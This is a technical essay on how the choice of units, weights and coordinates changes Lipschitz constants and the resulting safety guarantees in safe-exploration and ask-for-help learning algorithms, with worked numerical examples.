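# Units, scaling and coordinate choice in physical distance measures for safety guarantees

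## Distances between physical states and how a Lipschitz constant changes with them

A safety guarantee for a learning agent is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, the agent will with high probability avoid states where it could do lasting harm. The agent may be a rover, a car, the controller of a chemical plant or a program with a wider reach. Many of these theorems assume that danger changes gradually. If one patch of ground is safe, the ground ten centimetres further on is probably safe too, and a number called the Lipschitz constant limits how much more dangerous it can be.

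The Lipschitz constant is a rate, measured in risk per unit of distance, so its value depends on the unit chosen. For a rover's position on a map, changing the unit only means converting the constant. The problem is harder when a state includes a position, a speed and a temperature, because someone must decide how many kelvins count as much as one metre, and the mathematics does not determine the answer.

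### Why an agent needs a notion of nearness

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the word catastrophe for any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to the crash of a robotic vehicle. Most learning algorithms with proven performance try everything and keep what works, which is unsuitable when a single try can be fatal. Plaut and colleagues call the bare problem "hopeless" because an untried action might lead anywhere, and an agent that learns only by acting cannot tell where in advance. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that can only guess between two actions, one boundlessly good and the other boundlessly bad.

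A mentor is a supervisor whom the agent can ask what to do in its current state. A machine moving through a continuous world practically never meets the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answer to nearby states as well. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that an action the mentor judged right in one state is nearly as safe in a nearby one. They measure nearness by straight-line distance and add in a footnote that any metric space would do. This is mathematically correct, but it leaves the choice of metric to whoever applies the theorem.

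Some definitions, then. The state space is the set of all states a system can be in, usually lists of numbers such as position, velocity and temperature. A metric is a rule giving the distance d(x, x′) between any two states. It is zero only for identical states, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct way (the triangle inequality). The risk function p gives the probability of catastrophe in a state, or for an action taken there. The Lipschitz constant L of p is the smallest number for which

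|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

holds for every pair of states. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, define the constant as a supremum, or least upper bound: the supremum of the difference in the function divided by the distance. The ratio makes the unit plain. Probability has none, so L comes in "per metre", or per whatever the distance is in.

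Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, show how a guarantee uses L. Their agent starts in a set of states known to be safe. Every state has a safety value g, unknown to the agent, that must not drop below a threshold h. From noisy measurements the algorithm computes a lower bound l on the safety value of a state s′ that it has already certified. It may then certify a new state s if

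l − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

The value g(s) is at least g(s′) − L · d(s, s′), and g(s′) is at least l except with a small probability fixed beforehand, so g(s) is at least h. (The agent must also be able to reach s and return.) The same reasoning works for risk. If an operator tolerates a rise in risk of τ, every state within distance τ/L of a known one is acceptable. These states form the certified ball, which has radius τ/L.

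Far from any known state, the Lipschitz assumption doesn't help the agent decide whether to act or abstain. Liaw and Plaut compare a reward that stays high everywhere with one that falls by L per unit of distance from the one state known to be good. Both satisfy the assumption and agree at that state, but far from it the agent should act under the first and abstain under the second. If all the inputs lie that far away, no algorithm is guaranteed to do well.

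The covering number is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the state space. It determines how many examples or queries a guarantee needs, because each certified ball must have at least one known state at its centre. In n dimensions it grows roughly as (size/radius)^n, so in six dimensions a radius half as large as it could be requires about 64 times as many balls.

All this assumes that the Lipschitz constant L is known. Murali and colleagues make this assumption, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes it for the dynamics, reward and cost. In practice L is often estimated, which *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes as nontrivial.

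### How the constant depends on the weights

The usual way to get one distance out of mixed coordinates is a weighted norm. Multiply the difference in each coordinate by its own weight, square, add, and take the root:

‖Δx‖ = √[(w₁Δx₁)² + … + (wₙΔxₙ)²].

The weights carry units (1/m, 1/K), since otherwise the sum would add square metres to square kelvins. A program that computes plain Euclidean distance on raw numbers sets every weight to one in whatever units the data use. If the position column is changed from metres to millimetres and the code is not, position counts a thousand times as much relative to temperature as it did before. Dividing the position weight by a thousand as well would leave both the metric and L unchanged.

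For a differentiable risk function it is easy to derive how L responds. Write ∂ᵢp for the slope of the risk along coordinate i. A small step Δx changes the risk by the sum of the terms ∂ᵢp · Δxᵢ, and each term equals (∂ᵢp/wᵢ) · (wᵢΔxᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum is at most

√[(∂₁p/w₁)² + … + (∂ₙp/wₙ)²] · ‖Δx‖,

and a step in the worst direction, with each Δxᵢ proportional to ∂ᵢp/wᵢ², reaches that maximum. Adding up small steps along the straight line between two states extends the bound to large distances. Hence

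L = sup √[(∂₁p/w₁)² + … + (∂ₙp/wₙ)²],

with the supremum over all states. Distances multiply by the weights and slopes divide by them.

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, prove the general version, in which L is the supremum of the gradient's dual norm. The square root above is the dual of the weighted norm. Their theorem requires a convex domain, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, but physical state spaces are often not convex. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of a maze, where two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in Euclidean distance, though an agent may need many steps to travel between them. If the two points are 0.2 m apart and their risks differ by 0.5, L is at least 2.5 per metre, however small the risk's gradient is on either side of the wall.

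The phrase "the Lipschitz constant of the risk" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a distance metric. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (2024), a statistics paper, states that a function can only be Lipschitz relative to a given metric. Using weights in the metric causes no mathematical difficulty, and *Cautious optimization via data informativity* (2023) states its Lipschitz conditions for weighted norms from the outset, but the weights are hard to choose.

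### An example in metres and kelvins

Suppose a machine's risk rises by 0.2 per metre of position and by 0.01 per kelvin of temperature, and its operator tolerates a rise of 0.1. Three engineers certify the neighbourhood of the same known state. The first measures distance in metres and kelvins with both weights set to one, and the second uses millimetres and kelvins with the same weights. The third sets the weights equal to the slopes, 0.2 per metre and 0.01 per kelvin. The last column of the table gives a lower bound on the covering number for a state space 10 m long and 100 K wide, calculated by dividing the area of the space by the area of one ball.

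| Distance computed from | L | Certified ball reaches | Area of ball (m·K) | Balls needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metres and kelvins | 0.200 | 0.5 m or 0.5 K | 0.78 | 1,277 |
| millimetres and kelvins | 0.0100 | 10 mm or 10 K | 0.31 | 3,185 |
| weights matched to the slopes | 1.41 | 0.35 m or 7.1 K | 7.85 | 128 |

All three engineers are right, because each ball, drawn as an ellipse in the plane of position and temperature, touches the line where the risk has risen by exactly 0.1 without crossing it. The balls differ in how much of the safe region they leave out. In metres and kelvins, the steep slope along position almost entirely determines L, and the ball extends only half a kelvin, although a change of ten kelvins alone would have been acceptable. In millimetres and kelvins, the temperature slope dominates, and the ball extends only ten millimetres, although half a metre alone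 would have been acceptable. Matching the weights to the slopes gives a ball that falls a little short of the acceptable limit on each axis but has about ten times the area of the larger of the other two. No other pair of weights gives a larger area.

An engineer can also use a separate constant for each coordinate instead of combining the slopes into one number. Strong, Surya and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control*, where they need a bound on how fast a machine's unknown dynamics can vary. In the example, separate constants certify every state for which 0.2 per metre times the metres moved, plus 0.01 per kelvin times the kelvins changed, is at most 0.1. That region is a diamond that reaches the full 0.5 m and the full 10 K, with an area of 10 metre-kelvins. Each product is a pure number, so the engineer doesn't have to choose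 a conversion between metres and kelvins.

The gain also appears in their experiments. On a control problem with two state variables and only 50 random data points, the controller's average cost was 4.10 with uniform constants and 3.11 with a full matrix of separate ones, against an optimum of 2.96. As with matched weights, this approach requires a known bound on each slope, which an agent exploring an unfamiliar environment may not have.

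### Converting the constant, and forgetting to

In the table, L changes whenever the weights do. As long as the engineer recalculates L, a change of units can make a true bound more or less conservative but cannot make it false. Strong and colleagues measured the effect of conservatism by deliberately overstating their constants and rerunning the controller on four datasets. Doubling the constants raised the cost by 4 to 34 percent, and quadrupling them raised it by 10 to 61 percent. They note that understating the constants breaks the guarantee.

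Forgetting to convert L between units can understate it. Suppose someone copies L = 0.0100 from the millimetre program into one that works in metres. The radius τ/L is still 10, but now that means ten metres. A state four metres away, where the risk has risen by 0.8, lies well inside the supposedly certified ball. Copying 0.200 into the millimetre program instead gives a ball of half a millimetre or half a kelvin, which is safe but nearly useless. Copying a radius or a threshold without its unit causes the same errors.

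*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports the same asymmetry for a related measure of smoothness: an invalid bound easily leads to safety violations, while a very conservative one can leave the algorithm stuck. It also argues that every assumption used for safety should have a clear interpretation for practitioners. By that standard, a constant of 0.2 per metre is a good assumption because an engineer who knows the machine can dispute it. A constant of 0.200 per unit of √(m² + K²), which combines metres and kelvins, is a poor one because hardly anybody has an intuition for that unit.

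Some combinations need no conversion when every weight is multiplied by the same factor c, as happens when all coordinates are lengths and all are converted from metres to millimetres. Every distance is multiplied by c and L is divided by c, so the product of L and the radius, which is the rise in risk the ball allows, stays the same. The diameter of the state space divided by the radius also stays the same. The covering number at radius τ/L does not change either, because the balls contain exactly the same states as before. Going from metres and kelvins to millimetres and kelvins is not a uniform change. In that case the product of L and the radius remains 0.1, but the minimum number of balls rises from 1,277 to 3,185.

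These combinations are a useful test of a published algorithm. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains outside a trusted ball around the origin and learns cautiously inside it. They set the ball's radius to ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and divide the ball into cells of side T^(−1/(n+2)). Neither quantity has units. For a million rounds ln T is about 13.8, so the radius is 13.8 metres or 13.8 millimetres depending on the units of the inputs.

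Their theorem holds in both versions, since it concerns how total losses grow with T and the algorithm receives a correct L each time. But the product of L and the radius differs. If the reward can fall by 1 per metre, a single try near the edge of the trusted ball can reduce the reward by nearly 14 in the metre version and by about 0.014 in the millimetre version. An operator who cares about the worst single error as well as the long run would want to fix that product first and derive the radius from it. Liaw and Plaut do allow for tailoring the radius when something is known about the inputs.

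### Nonlinear coordinates

Changing units stretches each axis by a fixed factor. Other reparameterizations, such as replacing speed with kinetic energy or putting temperature on a nonlinear scale, stretch different parts of an axis by different amounts. The mild ones are bi-Lipschitz, meaning they multiply every distance by a factor between a and b, where a is positive and b is finite. If the original Lipschitz constant is L, the new one lies between L/b and L/a, so a finite constant stays finite.

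Every invertible linear change is of this kind. Changing from metres and kelvins to millimetres and kelvins gives a = 1 and b = 1,000, so the new constant must lie between 0.0002 and 0.200. Its true value is 0.0100. Someone who knew only a and b could safely use 0.200, but the resulting radius would be twenty times smaller than necessary.

A change of coordinates can make a finite Lipschitz constant L infinite if it introduces a square root near zero. Take a car of 1,000 kg whose risk rises by 0.02 for each metre per second of speed. In terms of speed, L is 0.02, and a tolerance of 0.1 gives a certified radius of 5 m/s around standstill. The car's kinetic energy E in joules is 500 times the square of its speed, so in terms of energy the risk above its value at rest is 0.02 · √(E/500). This rises at an average of 0.0004 per joule between 0 and 5 joules, 0.004 between 0 and 0.05 joules, and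 0.04 between 0 and 0.0005 joules. Each hundredfold narrowing of the interval makes the average slope ten times steeper, without limit. In terms of energy, L is therefore infinite and the certified radius around standstill is zero, even though the car is the same.

Over a limited range of speeds, a risk with a finite constant per joule also has a finite constant per metre per second, because energy changes at a bounded rate with speed. The problem arises only in the inverse map, from energy to speed, and only near zero. Excluding speeds below 1 m/s lowers the constant per joule to 0.00002 and raises the certified radius to 5,000 joules, but this does not help an agent whose only known safe state is standing still.

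Gottesman and colleagues instead compute the supremum only over pairs of states at least some distance α apart, and allow an extra margin in the bound for closer pairs. The resulting constant is finite for every bounded function on a bounded space. For the car, with α at 500 joules, the constant is 0.00004 per joule, so a tolerance of 0.1 certifies energies up to 2,500 joules, or about 2.2 m/s. That speed is above zero but less than half of what the speed coordinate gave.

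Their example has a different kind of infinite constant. An agent swims against a current towards a goal, and the value of its position (the reward it can still expect) drops abruptly wherever the goal becomes one more step away. The algorithm they tested did best with a finite substitute for L of about 1, close to the overall slope if the steps are ignored, and did badly with much larger or smaller values. The car's infinite constant disappears when speed is used as the coordinate again. But if the function has a jump, like the risk at the edge of a cliff, its constant stays infinite under every bi-Lipschitz change of coordinates, including any change of units or weights.

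## An agent that asks for help when a state is too far from known ones

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also need a finite constant. Theirs limits how much an agent can lose by copying the mentor's answer from one state to another. This is not quite the Lipschitz constant of the risk, because that loss can stay small even where the risk jumps.

### The mentor and local generalization

In their model an agent acts for T rounds. In each round it observes the current state s and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do there. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of μ over all rounds is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes μ because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, in the real world one sees whether a catastrophe happened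 but not how probable it was. The agent learns only what the mentor would do in the states where it asked.

The mentor is also the standard of comparison, and may be imperfect. In each round, subtract μ for the agent's action from μ for the mentor's action in the same state. The expected sum of these differences over the run is the additive regret. Plaut and colleagues want it to approach zero as T grows, and they want the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as well. Most of learning theory settles for a vanishing average loss per round, and by that standard a thousand crashes in a million rounds would look good. (It may seem odd that a total can shrink as T grows. The comparison is between runs of different planned length: the agent knows T beforehand and is more careful in longer runs.)

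Plaut and colleagues presented this model at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The extension, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), rebuilds the algorithm from more general parts and proves that it also earns nearly as much ordinary reward as the mentor. It first circulated in February 2025 as *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, and the final text appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026.

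Write π(s) for the mentor's action in state s. Local generalization means that for any two states

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖,

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Both probabilities on the left belong to the same state s, and only the actions differ. Imagine a road that turns abruptly from dry to icy. The risk of driving on jumps at the edge of the ice, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. But if the mentor would drive at the same crawl on both sides, copying the answer across the edge costs nothing, and local generalization can still hold with a finite L.

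If a mentor always picks the safest action, the ordinary Lipschitz assumption with constant L implies local generalization with constant 2L. Suppose the agent in state s copies the action the mentor chose at s′. At s′, that action is at least as safe as the one the mentor would choose at s. The safety of each action changes by at most L times the distance between the two states, so at s the copied action is less safe than the mentor's choice by at most 2L times that distance.

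### What is impossible

Without local generalization, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof by Plaut and colleagues uses random positions on a line from 0 to 1 and two actions. The line is divided into equal sections, many more than the agent has questions but many fewer than there are rounds. The mentor takes action 1 in one special section and action 0 everywhere else. The mentor's choice is always safe, and any departure from it is catastrophic. The agent will almost surely enter the special section and almost surely never ask there. If it takes action 0 in every section where it hasn't asked, it causes a catastrophe in the special one. If it takes action 1 in any of them, it has most likely picked the wrong section, which is also catastrophic.

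In this construction, the loss from copying can differ by 1 between two states that are arbitrarily close together, so L is infinite in every unit.

Local generalization alone is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues cut the same line into sections and let the right action vary between sections without any pattern. The wrong action is harmless at the borders of a section and worst at its midpoint, where it is as dangerous as L permits. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, a wrong guess carries an average 0.000025 chance of catastrophe. An agent that can ask for help far fewer than 10,000 times has to guess in nearly every section, so over a million rounds it guesses wrong about 500,000 times. Its chance of surviving is around e^(−12.5), or four in a million, even if it knows L and all the states in advance.

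The theorem requires only that L times the length of the line be finite, and that product has no unit, so this result does not depend on units either. To escape it, Plaut and colleagues add an assumption about the mentor, whose policy must belong to a known class of limited complexity. They measure complexity by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, two standard counts of how many different patterns of answers a class can produce. (With the VC dimension, which is the weaker requirement, an adversary may not choose the states exactly, only a reasonably spread-out distribution over them.)

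### The rule for asking

The algorithm in the extension runs a default learner in the background. In one version, this learner keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have given a different answer. The learner proposes an action in each round.

The agent then searches the stored states in which the mentor chose the proposed action for the one nearest to the current state. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows, and stores the current state with the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The agent searches only states with the same action because it can learn nothing about accelerating from a state in which the mentor braked, even one a centimetre away.

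The safety bound follows almost at once. If the agent acts on its own, there is a stored state within ε in which the mentor chose this very action, so by local generalization the agent loses at most L · ε. It loses nothing when the proposal agrees with what the mentor would have done. Call a round in which the two disagree a mistake. Then

additive regret ≤ L · ε · (expected number of mistakes).

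The number of mistakes depends on T, on the complexity of the mentor's policy and on how often the default learner asks, but not on distances. Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound, divided by the smallest value μ can take, for the logarithm of the agent's chance of surviving the whole run.

The price of a small ε is more questions. Suppose the agent asks at two states because both seem unfamiliar, the mentor gives the same answer at both, and the default learner had proposed that answer each time. The states must be more than ε apart, or the earlier one would have made the later one familiar. Only so many points can keep that distance inside a bounded region. In n dimensions the number is at most a constant times

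diameterⁿ / εⁿ

for each action, where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two states the agent meets. To this query term the full bound adds the default learner's random questions and the number of mistakes.

Plaut and colleagues balance the two sides by setting ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and letting the default learner ask about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of questions grows at that same rate, and the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million rounds, the learner asks 100,000 random questions in two dimensions and about 373,000 in six. Plaut and colleagues concede that for large n the bounds are "only barely sublinear".

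### From metres to kilometres

T is a count of rounds, so the formula T^(−1/(n+1)) gives ε no unit, but the algorithm compares ε with a distance. In practice, ε takes whatever unit the position data are in.

In this example, an agent moves on a floor of 6 by 8 metres. The state is its position, so n = 2, and the diameter is the floor's diagonal, 10 m. Copying an answer loses at most L = 0.1 per metre. For a million rounds, ε = 1,000,000^(−1/3) = 0.01. The table shows the results in three units, with L correctly converted for each.

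| Unit of position | Agent asks beyond | Most that one mistake can cost (L · ε) | Query term (diameter²/ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| millimetres | 0.01 mm | 0.000001 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| metres | 1 cm | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| kilometres | 10 m | 1 | 1 |

In metres a mistake costs at most a thousandth, so a hundred mistakes add at most 0.1 to the regret. But the query term equals T, and a promise to ask no more than a million questions in a million rounds is empty. Loose steps in the proof are not the main reason. One could lay out about 550,000 positions on this floor in a honeycomb pattern, each slightly more than a centimetre from its neighbours, and an agent led through them would ask at every one. (The constant in the proof is 3 in two dimensions, so the proven limit is in fact three million per action.)

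In kilometres, L is 100 per kilometre and the threshold is 0.01 km, the length of the floor's diagonal. Once the mentor has chosen a given action in an unfamiliar state anywhere on the floor, the agent treats the whole floor as familiar for that action. The query term is about 1, or at most 9 per action with the constant from the proof. But the loss from a single mistake may now be as large as 1, because the agent may copy an action from one corner to the opposite corner, where the mentor's own choice would be perfectly safe and the copied action is certain to cause catastrophe.

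The floor, the mentor and the agent's learning are the same in every row. In each row, the loss from a mistake times the square root of the query term is 1, because ε cancels and leaves L times the diameter, which has no unit. An engineer who chooses a unit for the data therefore also chooses a point on a fixed trade-off between safety and the number of questions the agent asks, perhaps without noticing.

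Setting ε = ℓ · T^(−1/(n+1)), where ℓ is some distance that matters in the problem, easily repairs this by making ε a length. ℓ could be the diameter or 1/L, the distance over which copying could become fatal. Both are 10 m on this floor. The agent then asks for help when a state is more than 10 cm from any known one, the loss from a mistake is at most 0.01, and the query term is 10,000, whatever the unit. However, someone has to know ℓ beforehand. The algorithm as published needs neither the diameter nor L, which Plaut and colleagues count among its advantages.

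### Why the limit survives and the promise for a given run does not

The theorem is correct in every row of the table. It describes how regret and questions behave as T goes to infinity. Changing from metres to kilometres multiplies the regret bound by a constant factor of 1,000, and 1,000 times T^(−1/6) still goes to zero.

A real machine runs for a particular number of rounds, T, and the factor matters at that T. After a million rounds, the loss from a mistake is 0.001 in the metre version. For the kilometre version to reach the same value, ε must fall by a factor of 1,000. Since ε shrinks only as the cube root of T, this takes 1,000³ times as many rounds, or 10¹⁵ in all. At one decision per second, a million rounds last under twelve days, and 10¹⁵ rounds last about 32 million years. The bound on total regret shrinks even more slowly, and making up the same factor there takes 10¹⁸ times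 as many rounds.

Plaut and colleagues prove bounds for a general ε in which distance appears only in the unit-free combinations L · ε and diameter/ε. The unit problem arises when they substitute T^(−1/(n+1)) for ε. The bound on the number of questions then adds the VC dimension, a pure number, to the diameter to the power n, which on this floor is an area. The sum is legitimate because asymptotic notation ignores constant factors, but the notation also hides the choice of unit.

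The first paper has the same feature. Its threshold is T^(−2/(2n+1)), or about 0.004 on the floor, which is 4 mm if distances are in metres and 4 m if they are in kilometres. The paper also gives another algorithm for states on a line. This algorithm divides the line into buckets of length 1/g(T), where g is a function of the number of rounds, and asks for help at most (diameter + 4) · g(T) times. For a 10 m corridor, that limit is 14 · g(T) in metres and 4.01 · g(T) in kilometres.

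The extension's result on ordinary reward depends on units in the same way. Plaut and colleagues show that if an algorithm's additive regret is at most R in every environment that satisfies the assumptions, it earns at most (T + 1) · R less reward than the mentor. If R is a thousand times larger when distance is measured in kilometres, the limit on lost reward is too. Since reward is between 0 and 1 per round, a limit above a million guarantees nothing over a million rounds.

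### When only one coordinate changes its unit

Converting from metres to kilometres rescales both sides of the floor equally, and L times the diameter stays at 1. Rescaling only one side changes that product, and no choice of ε can correct for the change.

Suppose the mentor's advice depends only on the position along the 6 m side, so copying an answer causes a loss of up to 0.1 per metre in that direction and none along the 8 m side. If someone then records the 8 m side in millimetres but leaves the other in metres, L stays at 0.1, because one metre along the short side still counts as 1. The diameter rises to about 8,000, so L times the diameter rises from 1 to about 800.

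With the repaired threshold of 0.1, a mistake still loses at most 0.01, but the agent now treats a state as unfamiliar if it is more than a tenth of a millimetre from known ones in the direction that doesn't matter. The number of positions at which it could be made to ask for help rises from about 5,500 to about 5.5 million. The query term in the theorem rises even more, from 10,000 to 6.4 billion, because the proof encloses all the states in one ball, which is mostly empty if the states lie in a strip 8,000 long and 6 wide. Bringing the query term back to 10,000 would require an ε of 80, and then a single mistake could lose everything.

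Recording the 6 m side in millimetres gives L = 0.0001, a diameter of about 6,000 and a product of 0.6, slightly better than the original 1. As with the weights matched to the slopes earlier, it helps to stretch the axis along which danger changes. An engineer who knows which axis that is can choose the units well, but one who simply keeps the sensors' units is relying on luck. A state that mixes metres with kelvins always involves such a choice.

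### An agent that can only act or abstain

In a model that Liaw and Plaut presented in 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, the agent has no one to ask for help. In each round it either commits to a policy prepared beforehand or abstains and earns exactly zero. It can earn at most 1 by committing but can lose any amount, and it learns nothing when it abstains.

Two negative results come first. Suppose the distance of the inputs from the origin has an infinite mean, as it does for some heavy-tailed distributions, and the reward for committing falls by L per unit of distance. Then an agent that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss. This affects standard algorithms for such problems, which start by trying every option once. The second result, mentioned earlier, is for inputs that all lie far from the state known to be good. If they lie at distance T,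 an agent that never commits can forgo a total reward of T, and an agent that commits even once can lose L · T − 1.

Their algorithm lies between these extremes. It abstains outside the trusted ball of radius ln T and, unlike the agent with a mentor, receives L as an input. It divides the ball into cells, or bins, of side w = T^(−1/(n+2)) and tracks the average reward so far in each. To this average it adds a margin for noise, which shrinks with every try, and a margin of L · √n · w for how much the reward can vary within the bin. Once the sum is negative, the agent abstains in that bin permanently. An untried bin might be good, so the agent always commits the first time it lands in one.

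The worst single loss can occur on that first try. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing at the origin is beneficial. The reward falls by at most L per unit of distance from there, and bins at the edge extend beyond the ball by at most their own diagonal, so no commit can lose more than L · (ln T + √n · w). For a million rounds in two dimensions, w is 0.032 and the radius is again 13.8. If the reward can fall by 0.1 per metre and the agent roams freely, the worst single loss is about 1.4 when distance is measured in metres and about 1,390 when it is measured in kilometres, which would take at least 1,390 perfect rounds to make up.

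On the small floor, with the origin somewhere on it, the unit affects what the agent can learn. In millimetres, the agent trusts a disc with a radius of 14 mm and abstains nearly everywhere else. In metres, the trusted disc covers the floor, the bins are 3.2 cm wide, and the margin for variation within a bin is 0.0045, so the agent can tell good places from bad ones. In kilometres, each bin is 32 m wide and the margin is 4.5. The reward can't fall below −1 on a floor this size, so the sum never becomes negative, and the agent keeps committing for the whole run, even if it loses nearly 1 each time.

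The formulas here also mix units: the final bound contains the factor L + σ², which adds a rate per metre to the variance of the noise in the rewards. But this agent already knows L, so it could set its radius to (ln T)/L and its bin size to w/L. The worst single loss would then be about 13.9, whatever unit of distance is used.

Liaw and Plaut did this in effect in their simulations, because their reward was 1 − |x|, for which L is 1. The inputs were numbers on a line, and the simulations ran for up to 500,000 rounds. With heavy-tailed inputs, a standard algorithm without caution did very badly, while theirs learned where to commit. With inputs from a bell curve, where far-off values are rare, the standard algorithm did well too. The results show the value of caution when the unit of distance fits the reward, but the simulations didn't test a unit that fits poorly.

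### Moving the origin

Switching from Celsius to kelvin does not change the distance between two temperatures, because the two units are the same size. L stays the same too. An agent that compares the current state with stored ones behaves as before, but the switch changes the behavior of an agent that measures familiarity by distance from zero.

Suppose a robot works in a cold store at about 5 °C, with temperature as the only coordinate. In Celsius, with a million rounds, the trusted range runs from −13.8 °C to 13.8 °C, which includes the store. The assumption that committing is worthwhile at the origin is reasonable if the robot works well at freezing point. In kelvin, the origin is absolute zero, where no robot works, so the assumption is false. The store, at 278 K, is far outside the trusted range, so the robot abstains for the entire run. ln T would not reach 278 until T, the number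 of rounds, was around 10¹²¹.

That failure is at least harmless. Suppose instead that the coordinate is a position on a loading dock and the map's zero is at the edge of the drop. The most dangerous place is then the centre of the trusted ball, and the agent commits the first time it lands in each bin inside the ball. The limit on the worst single loss also fails, because its proof assumes a positive reward at the origin.

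Liaw and Plaut describe the origin as fully "in-distribution", meaning typical of the situations the policy was prepared for. On this reading, the origin is a reference state that the engineer must choose. If the engineer names a state x₀ where committing is known to be beneficial and the algorithm uses the distance from x₀, Celsius and kelvin again give the same result. Writing 0 for x₀ does not affect the mathematics, but a program that reads raw sensor values will use the sensor's zero as the reference.

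### The defence that any encoding will do

Plaut and colleagues allow the state to be any encoding of the agent's situation, not only its physical position. This is their reply to the objection that physical distance may be a poor guide to danger. In their example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries a similar risk of cancer to a 3.1 mm spot with similar density and location. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, an encoding with size as a single number might violate local generalization, but a more nuanced encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar. They correctly add that the ordinary Lipschitz assumption raises the same questions about encodings.

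Suppose the right treatment changes at 3 mm and the wrong one causes a loss of 0.2. For spots of 3 and 3.1 mm, L must be at least 2 per millimetre, and the required L grows without limit as the two sizes get closer together on either side of the threshold. The encoding can then add a second coordinate that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. Any two spots on opposite sides of the threshold are now at least 1 apart, so L = 0.2 is enough. But whoever adds the coordinate has to know that the treatment changes at 3 mm, which is the kind of thing the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor.

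Plaut and colleagues also address this problem. Their agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L. It needs only a nearest-neighbour distance oracle, a procedure that returns the distance from the current state to the nearest one in a given set of stored states. The first paper makes the strongest claim, that it is enough for some suitable encoding to exist, even if the agent doesn't know which.

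This defence works better for coordinates than for units. If an oracle reports every distance in kilometres instead of metres, it still finds the same nearest neighbour, but the agent compares the reported number with ε and so asks for help in different states. Both encodings satisfy local generalization, with values of L that differ by a factor of 1,000, so knowing that a suitable encoding exists doesn't settle the scale. The operator still needs to know L, even though the agent doesn't. In the table for the floor, someone who doesn't know L can work out when the agent will ask and how large the query term is, but not how bad a mistake can be.

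Text inputs are commonly encoded as numbers without a physical unit. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) study an agent that labels embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a text. For each embedding, the agent either calls a costly expert or guesses and gets no feedback. Although an embedding has no unit, its numbers have a scale, and multiplying them all by ten would change which texts lie within a fixed distance of each other.

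The oracle is a strong requirement. In the first paper, Plaut and colleagues suggested that the distance could be the score of an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those it has seen before. They noted that many such methods exist. In the extension, they list the algorithm's reliance on perfectly computed distances as a limitation and compare it to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem.

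Errors in the distance weaken the safety bound. If the oracle can underestimate the distance to a state by up to δ, the agent may copy an answer over a distance of ε + δ, and the loss from a mistake may be as high as L · (ε + δ). In the example of the floor measured in metres, with ε at 1 cm, an oracle that is off by 10 cm raises the possible loss from 0.001 to 0.011. A detector whose score only ranks states by how unusual they look gives no δ, because there is no known way to convert its score to metres.

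## Exploring unknown ground with an assumed bound on how fast danger rises

An agent without a mentor can still learn which states are safe if it can measure danger in the states it already trusts. A rover can measure the ground around its wheels, and an engineer can measure how well a machine runs at its present settings. Neither can measure new ground or new settings without trying them, so both must assume a limit on how fast safety can change with distance.

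### Growing the certified region

In safe exploration, an agent starts with a few states known to be safe and measures the safety value at one of them. The margin is how far this value exceeds the safety threshold after an allowance for noise. The agent certifies every state within a distance of margin/L as safe, where L is the assumed bound on how fast the safety value can fall with distance. It then moves to a state near the edge of this certified ball and measures again.

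Suppose the safety value can fall by at most 0.1 per metre and the agent starts with a margin of 0.5. It certifies everything within 5 m. If it drives 4 m and finds a margin of 0.3, it certifies everything within 3 m of that point. Near the real edge of the safe region, the smaller margins allow only smaller steps, so the agent approaches the edge without crossing it.

Now suppose that L is wrong. If the agent uses 0.05 instead of 0.1, it certifies 10 m after the first measurement, and at that distance the safety value may already lie 0.5 below the threshold, so the agent could move into danger. If it uses 0.6, it certifies 0.83 m. On a map of one-metre cells that radius doesn't reach the next cell, so the agent never leaves its starting point. Too large an L often stops exploration completely, because the agent can only take a new measurement if an earlier one has certified a new location.

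### A simulated rover on Mars

The best-known method of this kind, SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015), searches for a machine's best settings while avoiding unsafe ones. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapted it to a rover. An engineer can switch directly between any two settings, but a rover has to drive across the ground between two places. The algorithm therefore sends the rover only to places that it can reach through certified ground and from which it can return. The return requirement rules out places such as a crater with a level floor that the rover could not climb out of.

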